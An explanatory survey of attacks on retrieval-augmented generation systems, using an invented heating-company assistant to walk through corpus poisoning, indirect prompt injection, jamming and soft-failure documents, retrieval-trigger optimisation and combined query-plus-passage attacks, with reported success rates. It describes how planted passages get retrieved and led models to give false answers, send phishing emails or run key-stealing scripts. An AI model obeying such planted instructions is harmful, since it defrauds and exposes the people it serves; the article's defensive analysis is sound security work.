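# How weaknesses in embeddings and retrieval combine with prompt injection and other attacks on RAG systems

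## What does a RAG system do, and in what ways can its weaknesses combine?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents relevant to a query and gives them to a language model along with the query. The model answers from those documents as well as from what it learned in training. Organisations use RAG because a language model's training data doesn't include last week's price list or a firm's internal leave policy, and retraining the model every time a document changes would be slow and expensive. With RAG, once someone adds the new price list to the document collection, the model can use it in its next answer.

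A chatbot without retrieval receives text only from its developer and its user, while a RAG system also receives text from whoever wrote the documents it retrieves. In most companies, that includes suppliers, customers, job applicants and anybody who can send an email. Many of the resulting weaknesses are minor on their own. A search index that ranks a junk document too high occasionally produces a poor answer, and a model that follows instructions found in documents does no harm as long as no document containing instructions reaches it. If a system has both weaknesses, an outsider can write a document that ranks high in the search results and contains instructions that control what the assistant tells an employee.

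### One document's path through a company assistant

In an invented example, staff at a manufacturer of heating systems use an assistant that answers questions from the shared drive, the mail system and the archive of support tickets. A supplier emails the company a four-page PDF with its new terms for returning faulty pumps.

A connector, a program with its own account on the mail system, ingests the PDF by copying the file and extracting its text. The extracted text can include words that a human reader would not notice, such as white letters on a white page. The system then cuts the text into chunks, often a few hundred words each, which are the units it embeds and retrieves. An embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. A vector database stores the embeddings,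 usually with the original wording and labels such as the source, the date and the groups that may see the chunk. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) calls this the offline indexing phase because it happens before anyone asks a question.

The online phase starts when a technician types "How long do we have to send back a faulty pump?" The system embeds the question with the same model and compares the result with the stored embeddings. A common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings if one pictures them as arrows from the same point:

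$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}=\frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

A value of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose the question's embedding is (1, 2, 2), which is an arrow of length 3.

| Chunk | Embedding | Dot product with the question | Length | Cosine |
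|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty exclusions | (2, 3, 6) | 20 | 7 | 0.95 |
| Return period for pumps | (0, 3, 4) | 14 | 5 | 0.93 |
| Depot addresses | (6, 2, 3) | 16 | 7 | 0.76 |
| Canteen menu | (2, −2, 1) | 0 | 3 | 0.00 |

The search passes on the k highest-scoring chunks, called the top-k. With k = 2, these are the chunks on warranty exclusions and the return period. A reranker, which is a second, slower model, then reads each chunk together with the question. It puts the return period first because only that chunk gives a number of days. A working system might fetch fifty chunks and keep five after reranking. The embedding model, the store, the similarity search and the reranker together make up the vector layer.

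Suppose the collection also holds a chunk from a stranger's document, with the embedding (4, 4, 7). Its cosine with the question is 26/27, about 0.96, so it ranks first. The formula does not take into account who wrote a text or whether it is true. The chunk with the return period, which holds the answer, drops to third. The search passes only the top two chunks to the reranker, so the reranker cannot bring it back.

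Next, the system joins the developer's standing instructions, the technician's question and the chosen chunks into one prompt. In *RAG Security and Privacy*, Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025) describe a retriever R that takes the question q and the collection D and returns a set of documents D_q. The model G then takes the augmented query q′ = (q, D_q) and produces the answer y = G(q′). Space in the prompt is finite, so the order of the chunks and the point at which the system cuts them off affect the answer. Palanisamy and colleagues identify this packing of evidence as a critical weakness that researchers have underexplored.

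The technician reads "thirty days", with a link to the supplier's returns form. An assistant with tools might then open a return ticket. Text also leaves the system through links and tool calls. When a browser automatically loads an image, it sends the image's full address to the server that hosts it, including any private data the model wrote into the address. The last step of EchoLeak, an attack chain against Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers disclosed in 2025, used this method.

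For the invented company, the people and services with access at each stage are roughly these:

| Stage | Who can write | Who can read |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Anyone who can place a file or message in a connected source, outsiders included | The connector, often with wider access than any one employee |
| Chunking | Engineers, who set the rules; the document's author, through layout and hidden text | The ingestion service and its logs |
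| Embedding | The supplier of the embedding model; the author, through the choice of words | The embedding service, which receives the plain text |
| Storage | The ingestion service, administrators, anyone with a write key | Administrators, anyone with a read key or a backup, other groups on the same database if the partition fails |
| Similarity search | The user, through the question | The search service |
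| Reranking | The user and the author, since the reranker reads both texts | The reranking service |
| Prompt assembly | The developer, the user and the author of every chosen chunk | The model and any prompt logs |
| Answer | The model, under the influence of everything in the prompt | The user and anyone who later opens the conversation |
| Link or tool call | The model, within the permissions that the developer gave it | The server or application at the other end |

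The supplier has no account at the company, yet the supplier's text gets from the first row to the prompt without anyone approving it. The connector can read nearly everything, but the technician should see only some of it, so the system has to reapply the original access limits somewhere between storage and answer. In a central cloud service, the provider may also see the queries and the retrieved passages, as Palanisamy and colleagues point out. Moving retrieval onto the user's own device avoids that, but it means a smaller index and weaker monitoring.

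### The attack classes

Much of the vocabulary for attacks on RAG systems comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of security risks.

Corpus poisoning means planting documents in the collection so that the system retrieves them and they change the output. The planted text may contain only false claims, with no instructions. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* also counts bad data added without malice as poisoning, and lists insiders and unverified data providers among the possible sources.

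In a direct prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in the query that override what the developer or user intended. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the system fetches, and the model follows them while working for a user who never saw them. OWASP's *LLM01*, an entry from an earlier edition of the list, says both attacks work because language models do not keep instructions and outside data apart, and concludes that no complete prevention exists inside the model. The 2026 edition takes the same position. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it advises designers to assume that the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail and to limit what the model is allowed to do when that happens.

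Embedding inversion reconstructs a text, in whole or in part, from its embedding, so someone who steals only the embeddings may still learn what the documents contained. Membership inference establishes only whether a given document is in the collection, but in a hospital, that can reveal that a named patient had a certain treatment. Arzanipour and colleagues define membership inference as a game in which a coin flip decides whether the test document comes from inside or outside the collection, and the attacker submits a question, sees the answer and guesses which. The system protects membership if no attacker can beat chance by more than a negligible margin.

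A tenant is a customer or group whose data should stay separate from others' on a shared system. Cross-tenant leakage occurs when one tenant learns something from another's data, most plainly when one tenant's question retrieves another's chunks. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced in partnership with OWASP, warns that attackers may be able to infer information about other customers' documents even with authentication controls in place.

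Denial of service makes the assistant useless to its legitimate users. An attacker can flood it with requests that require heavy computation. OWASP calls the underlying fault "unbounded consumption", a term that also covers running up the victim's bill. In a RAG system, an attacker can also deny service less conspicuously, by planting documents that cause the model to refuse ordinary questions. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several such attacks.

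Unsafe output handling occurs when the software around the model passes the model's text to a browser, database or command shell without checking it. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* likens this to giving users indirect access to extra functions, because anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the output. Excessive permissions, which OWASP calls "excessive agency", let the model do more than its task needs. Infosecurity Magazine attributes excessive agency to too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy.

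### Why one incident fits several categories

OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its list in August. It ranked the categories mainly by a vote of practitioners, which it checked against recorded incidents for the first time. The last column of the table below shows where each category applies in the heating company's assistant.

| OWASP category | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | Where it arises |
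|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | Prompt assembly |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 2 | Answer, link or tool call |
| Excessive Agency | 6 | 3 | Tool call |
| Supply Chain | 3 | 4 | Bought-in parts, such as the embedding model |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | 5 | Ingestion, or the training of a model |
| Unbounded Consumption | 10 | 6 | Any stage that costs money to run |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Answer |
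| Hidden Context Exposure (in 2025, System Prompt Leakage) | 7 | 8 | Prompt assembly |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | 9 | Embedding, storage and search |
| Improper Output Handling | 5 | 10 | Between the answer and whatever receives it |

Vector and Embedding Weaknesses moved from LLM08 in the 2025 list to LLM09 in the 2026 list. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post by a security vendor, reports that the category's scope did not change. LLM08 now refers to Hidden Context Exposure, so a security finding that cites "LLM08" without a year is ambiguous.

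The categories overlap, as OWASP's own examples show. The 2025 entry on vector weaknesses illustrates data poisoning with a résumé. An unqualified applicant hides white-on-white text in the file, with instructions to recommend the candidate. A screening system that uses RAG processes the file, including the hidden text. When someone later asks about the applicant's qualifications, the model follows the instructions and recommends the applicant. The applicant has both poisoned the corpus and carried out an indirect prompt injection. OWASP's earlier list had a very similar résumé example under prompt injection, and *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* includes both a résumé with instructions split into several pieces and an altered document in a RAG repository. If the screening system could also send interview invitations, excessive agency would apply as well.

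The two lists also differ in how they classify web pages that make a summarising tool leak the user's conversation. The earlier list puts one such case, in which the data leaves through an image link, under prompt injection. The 2025 edition puts a similar case under improper output handling, because the application sent the data out without validating the model's output.

The taxonomy's headings name different kinds of things, so two people may file the same incident differently without either being wrong. Prompt injection is something an attacker does, a vector weakness is a fault in a component, and misinformation is an outcome. MITRE, the non-profit organisation behind the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaws, is stricter about these distinctions. Its *CWE-1426*, the entry on unvalidated output from generative AI, describes prompt injection as an attack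 that works against many different weaknesses and tells analysts to look for the root cause before they choose a label. The same problem arises in conventional software. MITRE's *Chains and Composites* notes that two code scanners can report different flaws in the same program and both be right, if one has found the first flaw in a chain and the other has found a flaw that results from it.

Labelling rules also affect which attacks appear common in the research literature. Xu and colleagues give each attack a primary label for the first point in the pipeline where it acts, and record later points as secondary labels. Of the 64 attack papers in their survey, 42 count as poisoning before retrieval, 5 as manipulation of retrieval, 16 as extraction of private knowledge and 1 as exploitation of retrieved context, the category that includes indirect prompt injection. The last count understates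 the research on indirect injection. Attacks such as Phantom and ConfusedPilot plant documents that carry commands, but they count as poisoning because the planting comes first.

### Enabling, amplifying and making last

An attack chain is a sequence of steps that ends in harm, with each step making the next possible. A compound attack uses two or more entry points or attack classes together, such as a planted passage plus an addition to the user's query. MITRE draws a related distinction for ordinary software. In its "chains", one weakness creates the conditions for another. For example, a program miscalculates a size, reserves too little memory, and then writes data past the end of that memory. In its "composites", several weaknesses must be present at the same time, so removing any one of them makes the combination unexploitable.

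Within a chain or a compound attack, one weakness can act on another in three ways.

One weakness can enable another. Suppose a fraudster takes over the pump supplier's mailbox and sends the heating company a revised PDF, with a hidden line instructing the assistant to give a different bank account for refunds. The line has no effect until an accounts clerk asks where a refund should go and the search retrieves the chunk containing it. The model could not have followed the instruction if retrieval had not delivered it. MITRE compares many prompt injections to second-order SQL injection, an attack on databases in which the hostile text reaches the vulnerable component indirectly, through another part of the system.

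One weakness can also amplify another. The fraudster could plant the passage without knowing how the company's staff phrase their questions, but would have to guess at the wording. If a badly configured log exposes a month of questions and answers, the fraudster can learn that clerks write "pump credit" where an outsider would write "refund", and word the passage to match. The leak makes the injection more likely to reach its target. Arzanipour and colleagues sort attackers by their access to the model's internals and their knowledge of the data. In their terms, the leak turns an "unaware observer" into an "aware observer". Invicti's account of OWASP's 2026 entry on hidden context gives a similar example, in which a leaked description of the assistant's tools makes excessive agency easier to exploit.

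Finally, one weakness can prolong the effects of another. An injection typed into a chat may end with the session, but Invicti notes that one in a RAG collection affects every later interaction that reads from that collection. The heating company's assistant also saves a summary of each resolved question in the ticket archive, which is one of its own sources. The summary of the clerk's exchange includes the false account number. Even after administrators find and delete the fraudulent PDF, the next clerk who asks gets the false number from the summary.

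The three differ in what would happen if the first weakness were repaired. If it enabled the attack, the attack would not happen. If it amplified the attack, the attack could still happen, but less often or with less damage. If it made the attack last, the attack would still happen but then stop. At the heating company, different people would probably make these repairs, since the team that runs the search may have no control over the logs or over what the assistant writes to the ticket archive.

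## How does a planted passage get retrieved and then steer the answer?

For the refund fraud at the heating company to work, the search had to return the chunk with the hidden line when the clerk asked about refunds, and the model then had to give out the fraudster's account number. Any attack that relies on planted text faces the same two conditions. The passage must rank in the top k for the victim's question, and the model must then believe the passage or obey it. A passage that the search leaves out has no effect, so the probability of success is a product:

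$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{passage in top }k)\times P(\text{model adopts it}\mid\text{passage in top }k)$$

If a planted passage reaches the model for 90% of questions and the model adopts it in 60% of those cases, the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result, is 54%. Getting a passage retrieved can conflict with getting the model to adopt it, because text that resembles the question ranks well, but the words that persuade or command a model may not resemble the question.

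### PoisonedRAG's two-part passage

Early work dealt mainly with ranking. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues planted passages that they had altered token by token (a token is a word or word fragment). According to *RevPRAG* (2024), a paper on detecting poisoned passages, they chose the changes to make each passage more similar to a set of training questions. Text made this way can rank high even if it is gibberish that gives the model no answer to repeat.

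Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, added a part written for the model. The attacker picks a question Q and a wrong answer R, then builds a passage

$$P=S\oplus I$$

where ⊕ joins two texts end to end. I is the part for generation. The attacker has a language model write it so that a model with only I as context will answer Q with R. S is the part for retrieval, and it comes in two versions:

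$$S=Q\quad\text{(black-box)}\qquad\qquad S=\arg\max_{S'}\ \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\,f_T(S'\oplus I)\big)\quad\text{(white-box)}$$

Here f_Q and f_T are the models that embed questions and passages, and Sim is the similarity measure. In the black-box version, the attacker cannot see inside the retriever and copies the question to the front of the passage. A planted passage for the heating company would open with "How long do we have to send back a faulty pump?" and continue with a sentence or two about a ninety-day return period. In the white-box version, the attacker has the retriever's parameters. According to *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, this version uses HotFlip, a method that calculates which token swaps would raise the similarity most.

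Zou and colleagues tested the black-box version on Natural Questions (NQ), a standard question set paired with 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. They planted five passages for each target question and reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 97%, while five earlier attacks stayed below 70%. The search returned five passages per question, so if it retrieved all five planted passages, the attacker controlled every passage the model read.

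White-box access adds little. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compares the two versions with a single planted passage per question. On NQ, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the model, the black-box version had an attack success rate of 69% and the white-box version 67%. The search already returned the black-box passage for 99% of questions, so the white-box optimisation could barely improve retrieval.

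### Why the 97% did not last

In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran thirteen attacks under the same conditions, with GPT-4o-mini as the default model and five retrieved passages. Black-box PoisonedRAG reached 62% on NQ. They attribute the difference from the original result mainly to the model, since the original experiment used Google's PaLM 2, which is no longer available.

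A much larger drop came when they changed the collection. In the original NQ, most questions retrieve only one passage that contains the correct answer, which leaves four places for an attacker. Zhang, Xin and colleagues built a medium and a large expansion of each dataset by adding further passages with the correct answer. The ASRs on NQ changed as follows:

| Attack | What the passage carries | Original | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
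|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | A false fact | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | A claim that the true answer is out of date | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| Prompt injection, white-box | An instruction to give the target answer | 97% | 14% | 10% |
| JamInject | An instruction to refuse | 85% | 3% | 2% |

Part of the fall occurs because the new passages compete for the same five places, so the search returns fewer of the planted ones. The benchmark also reports an F1-score for retrieval, which is high only if the search returns most of the planted passages and little else. For PoisonedRAG, this score fell from 0.96 to 0.48 and then to 0.19.

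*Practical Poisoning Attacks* introduced CorruptRAG, an attack that shows the effect of adoption. On the medium expansion, its AK variant had a lower F1-score than PoisonedRAG (0.40 against 0.48), but its ASR was more than four times as high. A CorruptRAG passage mentions the true answer and labels it outdated. Correct passages elsewhere in the context then no longer contradict the planted one, because a reader would expect to find such passages if the answer had recently changed. This probably explains why CorruptRAG works better than PoisonedRAG when the context contains many correct passages.

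In the benchmark, retrieving more passages did little to help against the attacks on the original NQ, because the extra passages were mostly irrelevant. All ten language models that Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested were vulnerable, although Anthropic's Claude resisted much better than the others. Attacks were less effective in multi-turn conversations, because the system rewrites each question before searching, so the planted copy of the question matches less closely.

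Systems that rank by the dot product were also easier to attack than those that rank by cosine. The dot product grows with the length of a chunk's embedding, so an attacker can raise the score without bringing the chunk closer in meaning to the question. In the earlier three-number example, the depot addresses have a dot product of 16 with the question and the return period has 14, although the return period has the higher cosine.

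The expanded datasets resemble a real collection more closely for some questions than for others. A well-known fact may appear in hundreds of documents, while the return period for one supplier's pumps may appear in a single PDF. An attacker who can choose the question will prefer one whose answer appears in few documents.

Work from 2026 has concentrated on making a single passage more persuasive. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents each planted passage as a news item about a correction. For example, a passage about who played Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility* says that earlier cast lists named Greg Wise, but cites invented, newly catalogued studio contracts and says that several film archives now credit Hugh Grant. The language model that wrote the draft then answers the question using only that draft, and the attacker has it revise the draft if the answer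 is not the intended one. With one passage per question, the attack success rate was 86–91% on NQ, 74–80% on HotpotQA (questions that need facts from more than one passage) and 61–63% on MS MARCO (questions from web search).

Those figures are weak evidence about ranking. Lu and colleagues indexed only the clean passages that belonged to their 100 sampled questions: between 115 and 127 passages for NQ, 200 for HotpotQA and 9,139 for MS MARCO. They warn against reading the results as retrieval from the full collections. A planted passage that competes with about 120 others, nearly all on different subjects, should reach the top k easily. The experiment is better evidence that models accept a well-told correction, though the four models tested were small, with eight billion parameters or fewer.

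### False facts, instructions, refusals and vague answers

Tran and colleagues distinguish planted documents that act as misleading evidence from those that carry instructions. A false fact contains no command, so a filter that looks for commands won't catch it, and the model uses it as the designers intended it to use retrieved text. But its effect is limited to its subject, so a false return period can only spoil answers about returns. An instruction can be written for any action the system can take, such as sending an email, even if the action is unrelated to the question. But it tends to stand out in a collection of price lists and manuals.

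Attackers also plant text to cause denial of service. Shafran and colleagues showed in 2025 that one "blocker" document could make a RAG system refuse a chosen question, an attack they call jamming. Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested three ways of producing such documents. A plain instruction to refuse had an ASR of 85% on the original NQ, and a document written by a language model had 87%. The most elaborate method, which optimises the text step by step, reached 59%.

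*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "soft failure", in which the model writes fluently about the subject but never commits to an answer. Asked about the origin of the song "Hotel California", it discusses the song and then cites invented disagreements between sources. Developers train models to hedge when evidence conflicts, and the attack exploits this by introducing false conflicts. Soft failures are harder to notice than refusals. If an assistant that used to answer questions about pump returns suddenly says "I don't know", someone will probably look into it, but users are likely to blame a noncommittal answer on gaps in the collection.

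Their attack, DEJA, extends the two-part passage to three parts: the question, a "hook" and a payload. The hook uses vocabulary from the question to help the passage rank, and it leads into the payload so that the change of subject doesn't look abrupt. To improve the payload, the attacker generates a population of candidates and has a language model score how useful an answer each one produces, on the basis of whether the answer resolves the question, how specific it is and how much new information it holds. The best candidates become the parents of the next round. The score to aim for lies in a middle band, because a very low score would mean an obvious refusal and a high one would mean that the user got an answer. For a usefulness score u and a target τ, the fitness of a candidate is

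$$F=\frac{1}{D(u)+\epsilon},\qquad D(u)=|u-\tau|\times\begin{cases}\lambda & \text{if } u \text{ lies above the band}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and λ is an extra penalty for answers that are still too helpful. DEJA produced soft failures in more than 79% of cases and outright refusals in fewer than 15%. Most of the tests used Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which are old models by 2026, although Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues report that the documents also work against proprietary systems without further tuning.

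### The retrieval barrier for instructions

An instruction to ignore the other documents has almost nothing in common with a question about pumps, so an embedding search is unlikely to return it. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies of indirect prompt injection mostly avoided this problem. In some, the user asked about the "latest email", which the attacker had sent. In others, the collection held only the malicious text. When Chang and colleagues planted a plain instruction in eleven standard collections and asked ordinary questions, it never reached the top five results.

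Their remedy, from the attacker's point of view, resembles PoisonedRAG's split. They put a short "trigger fragment" x in front of an "attack fragment" A, which holds the instruction, and score the result against the question q:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{sim}\big(E(q),\,E(x\oplus A)\big)$$

E is the embedding model. The passage enters the top k if f(x) is higher than the similarity of the k-th best clean document. The attacker cannot see the collection to find that threshold, so they try to make f(x) as high as possible. To search for x, they only need to send texts to the embedding model and get embeddings back. The search starts with thousands of random token sequences, scores them, keeps the best fifth, and draws the next batch from a distribution shifted towards the tokens in that fifth. After thirty rounds and up to 150,000 scored texts, it produces a trigger of about ten tokens. This costs $0.21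 per question with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.

Chang and colleagues tested 100 questions on each collection, with one planted text per question. On seven of the collections, triggers of five to ten tokens brought the text into the top five almost every time. MS MARCO and ArguAna, a collection of arguments, were harder, and triggers of about fifteen tokens typically succeeded more than 80% of the time. Copying the question, as black-box PoisonedRAG does, succeeded only about 20% of the time on ArguAna. Collection size, which ranged from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, made no visible difference. Success depended on how closely the best clean documents matched the question. On MS MARCO, the fifth-best clean document had an average similarity of 0.75 when the attack worked and as much as 0.82 when it failed. This agrees with the benchmark's finding that a planted passage does worst where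 the collection already answers the question well.

The attacker needs a good guess at the user's question, but not its exact wording, because rewording the question lowered the retrieval rate by less than ten percentage points on most datasets. The attacker also needs to know or guess the embedding model. A trigger built on a small Qwen model worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's model, while triggers built on OpenAI's model worked 74% of the time on average across the models tested. A leaked query log would show what users ask, and a vendor's documentation might name the embedding model.

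Chang and colleagues then tested complete attacks on an assistant with access to one user's mail from the Enron archive, a public collection of company email. They generated ten questions about the mail and planted one malicious email for each. The results below are for their strongest version, which combines the trigger, the question and the instruction.

| Attacker's goal | Planted email retrieved | ASR, GPT-4o | ASR, GPT-4o-mini |
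|---|---|---|---|
| Give a fixed false answer | 100% | 16% | 4% |
| Send an email with a phishing link | 100% | 84% | 74% |
| Send a phishing link to every contact | 98–100% | 98% | 84% |
| Run a script that steals login keys, one agent | 100% | 2% | 22% |
| Run the same kind of script, several agents | 100% | 80% | 36% |

Retrieval is almost perfect in every row, yet the attack success rate ranges from 2% to 98%. GPT-4o seldom ran the script when working alone. In the multi-agent system, one agent reads the mail and another runs code. Chang and colleagues suggest that the second agent treats the script as an ordinary request from the first agent because it never sees the email the script came from.

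The paper calls retrieval the decisive bottleneck. That is right for an instruction with no text added before it, but the mail experiment supports the claim less than the tests on standard collections do. In that experiment, copying the user's question into the email got it retrieved every time for four of the five goals. On some of those goals, this email still succeeded less often than the optimised version, for example 56% against 80% for GPT-4o in the multi-agent system. Since both emails had reached the model, the difference must come from what happened after retrieval, or from chance, as there were only ten questions.

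### What a reranker changes

All these attacks target the similarity search, but many working systems then pass its results to a reranker. Suppose the technician asks again about returning a faulty pump. The heating company's search passes its top four chunks to the reranker, which keeps the best two. An attacker plants one of two passages. Version A consists of trigger words and an instruction to email the customer list. Version B repeats the question and states that the return period is ninety days. The scores in this example are invented.

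| Chunk | Search score | Reranker score |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty exclusions | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Return period (thirty days) | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Returns form | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Pump installation | 0.70 | not scored |
| Depot addresses | 0.62 | not scored |
| Planted, version A | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| Planted, version B | 0.79 | 0.96 |

The fourth-best clean chunk scores 0.70, so a planted passage has to score higher than that to reach the reranker. Both versions do, and either one pushes out the chunk on pump installation. Version A ranks first in the search. The reranker then compares the passage with the question and puts it last of the four, because it contains nothing about returning pumps. The model receives the true return period and the returns form.

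Version B comes third in the search. If the system had no reranker and passed on the top two chunks, version B would not have reached the model. The reranker moves it to first place because it repeats the question and gives a number of days, which makes it look like an excellent answer. The reranker scores relevance and cannot check whether the supplier really allows ninety days. In general, a reranker removes planted passages whose high similarity comes from tricks of wording, but promotes those that seem to answer the question directly. If the reranker is itself a general-purpose language model, it may also follow instructions in the passage.

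Few experiments have tested this step. Chang and colleagues did not test their attack against rerankers or hybrid search, which combines embeddings with other methods such as keyword matching, and they acknowledge that either might weaken it. In their standard set-ups, Zhang, Xin and colleagues and Lu and colleagues pass the search results straight to the model. Researchers have also studied how to write text that ranks highly for a chosen query, but Chang and colleagues say that work measured only rank, not how a model then responded. None of these studies reports an ASR for a system with a reranker. By the reasoning above, PoisonedRAG-style false facts would probably survive reranking better than a ten-token trigger followed by an unrelated instruction.

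### A false conclusion from two documents

The attacks described so far put the whole false claim or command in one passage. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits it between two passages, so a filter that checks one document at a time never finds the false answer attached to the subject of the question.

In one of their examples, the question is how many episodes the fourth season of the television series *Chicago Fire* has. The attacker invents a second series, *Seattle Fire*. An "attribute document" says that the fourth season of *Seattle Fire* has 26 episodes, and a "bridge document" says that the two series have the same number of episodes in their fourth seasons. A model that reads both answers 26, a false claim about *Chicago Fire* that neither document states.

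The attack fails if the search returns only one of the two documents. The attacker therefore begins each with the question and ends it with keywords from the question. With Contriever, a common retriever, the search returned both documents for every target question on NQ and HotpotQA and for 95% of those on MS MARCO.

The attacker also adds a short tag to each document. One tag presents the statement as authoritative, and the other tells the model to treat the two subjects as identical. These tags are close to instructions, and the attack depends on them as well as on the logic trap. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues retrieved ten passages per question, two of them planted. On NQ with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the full attack reached an ASR of 88%, compared with 42% without the tags.

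Much of that difference comes from repeated attempts. The attacker first tries one pair of tags for all questions. If the pair fails on a question, the attacker tries up to 24 variations against the victim's model and keeps one that works, so the headline figures reflect up to 25 attempts per question. With the shared tags alone, the ASR was 50% on NQ and 22% on MS MARCO. The MS MARCO figure is lower than the 40% without tags, and the variations raised it to 83%. The attacker can make these attempts before planting anything, by pasting the two documents into a query, but this requires access to the victim's system.

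Zhang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning makes a model more vulnerable. This is plausible because a model that cannot connect the two documents cannot reach the false conclusion. Their main evidence is a comparison by model size. On NQ, the full attack reached 88% against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 46% against the much smaller Llama 2 7B. However, these models differ in age, developer and ability to follow instructions as well as in reasoning, and any of those differences could contribute to the gap.

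The other results support the claim less well. Grok-4-Fast-Reasoning is built to reason before it answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo is a much older and weaker model, and Gemini 2.0 Flash has no separate reasoning phase. Their ASRs on NQ, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, in that order, were:

| Model | Two documents without tags | Full attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.7%, 51.3%, 33.3% | 80.3%, 85.0%, 81.0% |
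| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 42.0%, 66.0%, 40.0% | 88.0%, 90.3%, 83.3% |
| Grok-4-Fast-Reasoning | 49.0%, 61.3%, 28.0% | 83.6%, 87.6%, 81.6% |

Grok's rates are not consistently higher than the other models', as they should be if reasoning drove the vulnerability. The difference should be clearest in the column without tags, where the attack depends entirely on the model's inference, but there Grok has the highest rate on NQ and the lowest on MS MARCO. Under the full attack, Grok's rate is within about three points of GPT-3.5-Turbo's on every dataset, and Gemini's is higher than both.

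A weaker version of the claim fits the figures better. A model must be able to join two statements, which some small models cannot do, but reasoning ability beyond that point makes no clear difference in either direction. Better reasoning did not protect Grok, though a reasoning model might have noticed that eight other passages contained nothing about *Seattle Fire*. To test the original claim properly, researchers would have to run the same model with reasoning on and off, using the two documents without tags and allowing one attempt per question.

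## Do combined attacks succeed more often than their parts?

Attackers who can plant text in a document collection can sometimes also alter the questions that users send. Combining the two attacks might succeed far more often than using either alone, or one of them might account for nearly all the successes. A high success rate for the combination doesn't show which is true without the success rate of each attack alone.

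### Four conditions

To measure an interaction between attacks A and B, researchers have to test neither attack, A alone, B alone and both, with the same questions, models, prompt and scoring. If the four ASRs are $p_0$, $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_{AB}$, the excess of the combination over the separate effects is

$$I=(p_{AB}-p_0)-(p_A-p_0)-(p_B-p_0)=p_{AB}-p_A-p_B+p_0$$

Suppose a fraudster's target answer appears in 2% of the heating company's answers without any attack, 10% when the fraudster alters questions, 7% when they plant documents and 80% when they do both. The excess is 80 − 10 − 7 + 2 = 65 percentage points. The no-attack rate matters because some target outputs occur anyway. If a model often says "I don't know", an attack meant to cause refusals will appear to work even if it does nothing.

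The formula is misleading when the separate rates are high. If A and B each succeed 60% of the time and the target never appears by chance, the excess can't be higher than −20 points, because ASR can't exceed 100%. In such cases, it helps to compare the combined rate with the rate expected if the two attacks worked independently. At least one would then succeed in 1 − (0.4 × 0.4) = 84% of cases, so a combined rate of 95% would still be higher than expected.

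Averages can also hide which questions an attack affects. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) proposes saving four matched answers for each query, with controls. These show whether a wrong answer depends on the planted passages and whether one passage is enough.

### How PIDP-Attack works

*PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines a changed query with planted passages. The attacker can change queries on their way from the user to the system, for example through a compromised browser plugin or proxy server, and can add a few passages to the collection. The attacker chooses a question S and a false answer to it without knowing what users will ask.

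The attacker appends a suffix δ(S) to every query q and plants n passages that open with S:

$$q'=q\oplus\delta(S)\qquad\qquad p_i=S\oplus b_i,\quad i=1,\dots,n$$

The suffix contains text that makes the user's task look finished, an instruction to ignore earlier instructions, and the question S. A language model writes each body $b_i$, a paragraph that supports the false answer. At the heating company, S might be "Which account should refunds go to?" When the technician asks about returning a faulty pump, the system embeds that question and the suffix together. The suffix moves the embedding towards text about refund accounts, so the search returns the planted passages. The model then receives an instruction to answer S and several passages that give the fraudster's account number.

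Wang, Liu and colleagues tested this on NQ, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, with eight language models and the Contriever retriever. They planted five passages and retrieved the top five. For each model and dataset, they ran ten rounds of ten queries and counted a response as a success if it contained the exact false answer. The table gives averages over the eight models.

| Attack | Change to the query | Planted passages | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Average |
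|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIDP-Attack | Fixed suffix | Five about one chosen question | 99.5% | 99.4% | 95.5% | 98.1% |
| PoisonedRAG | None | Five for each known query | 91.8% | 97.0% | 87.3% | 92.0% |
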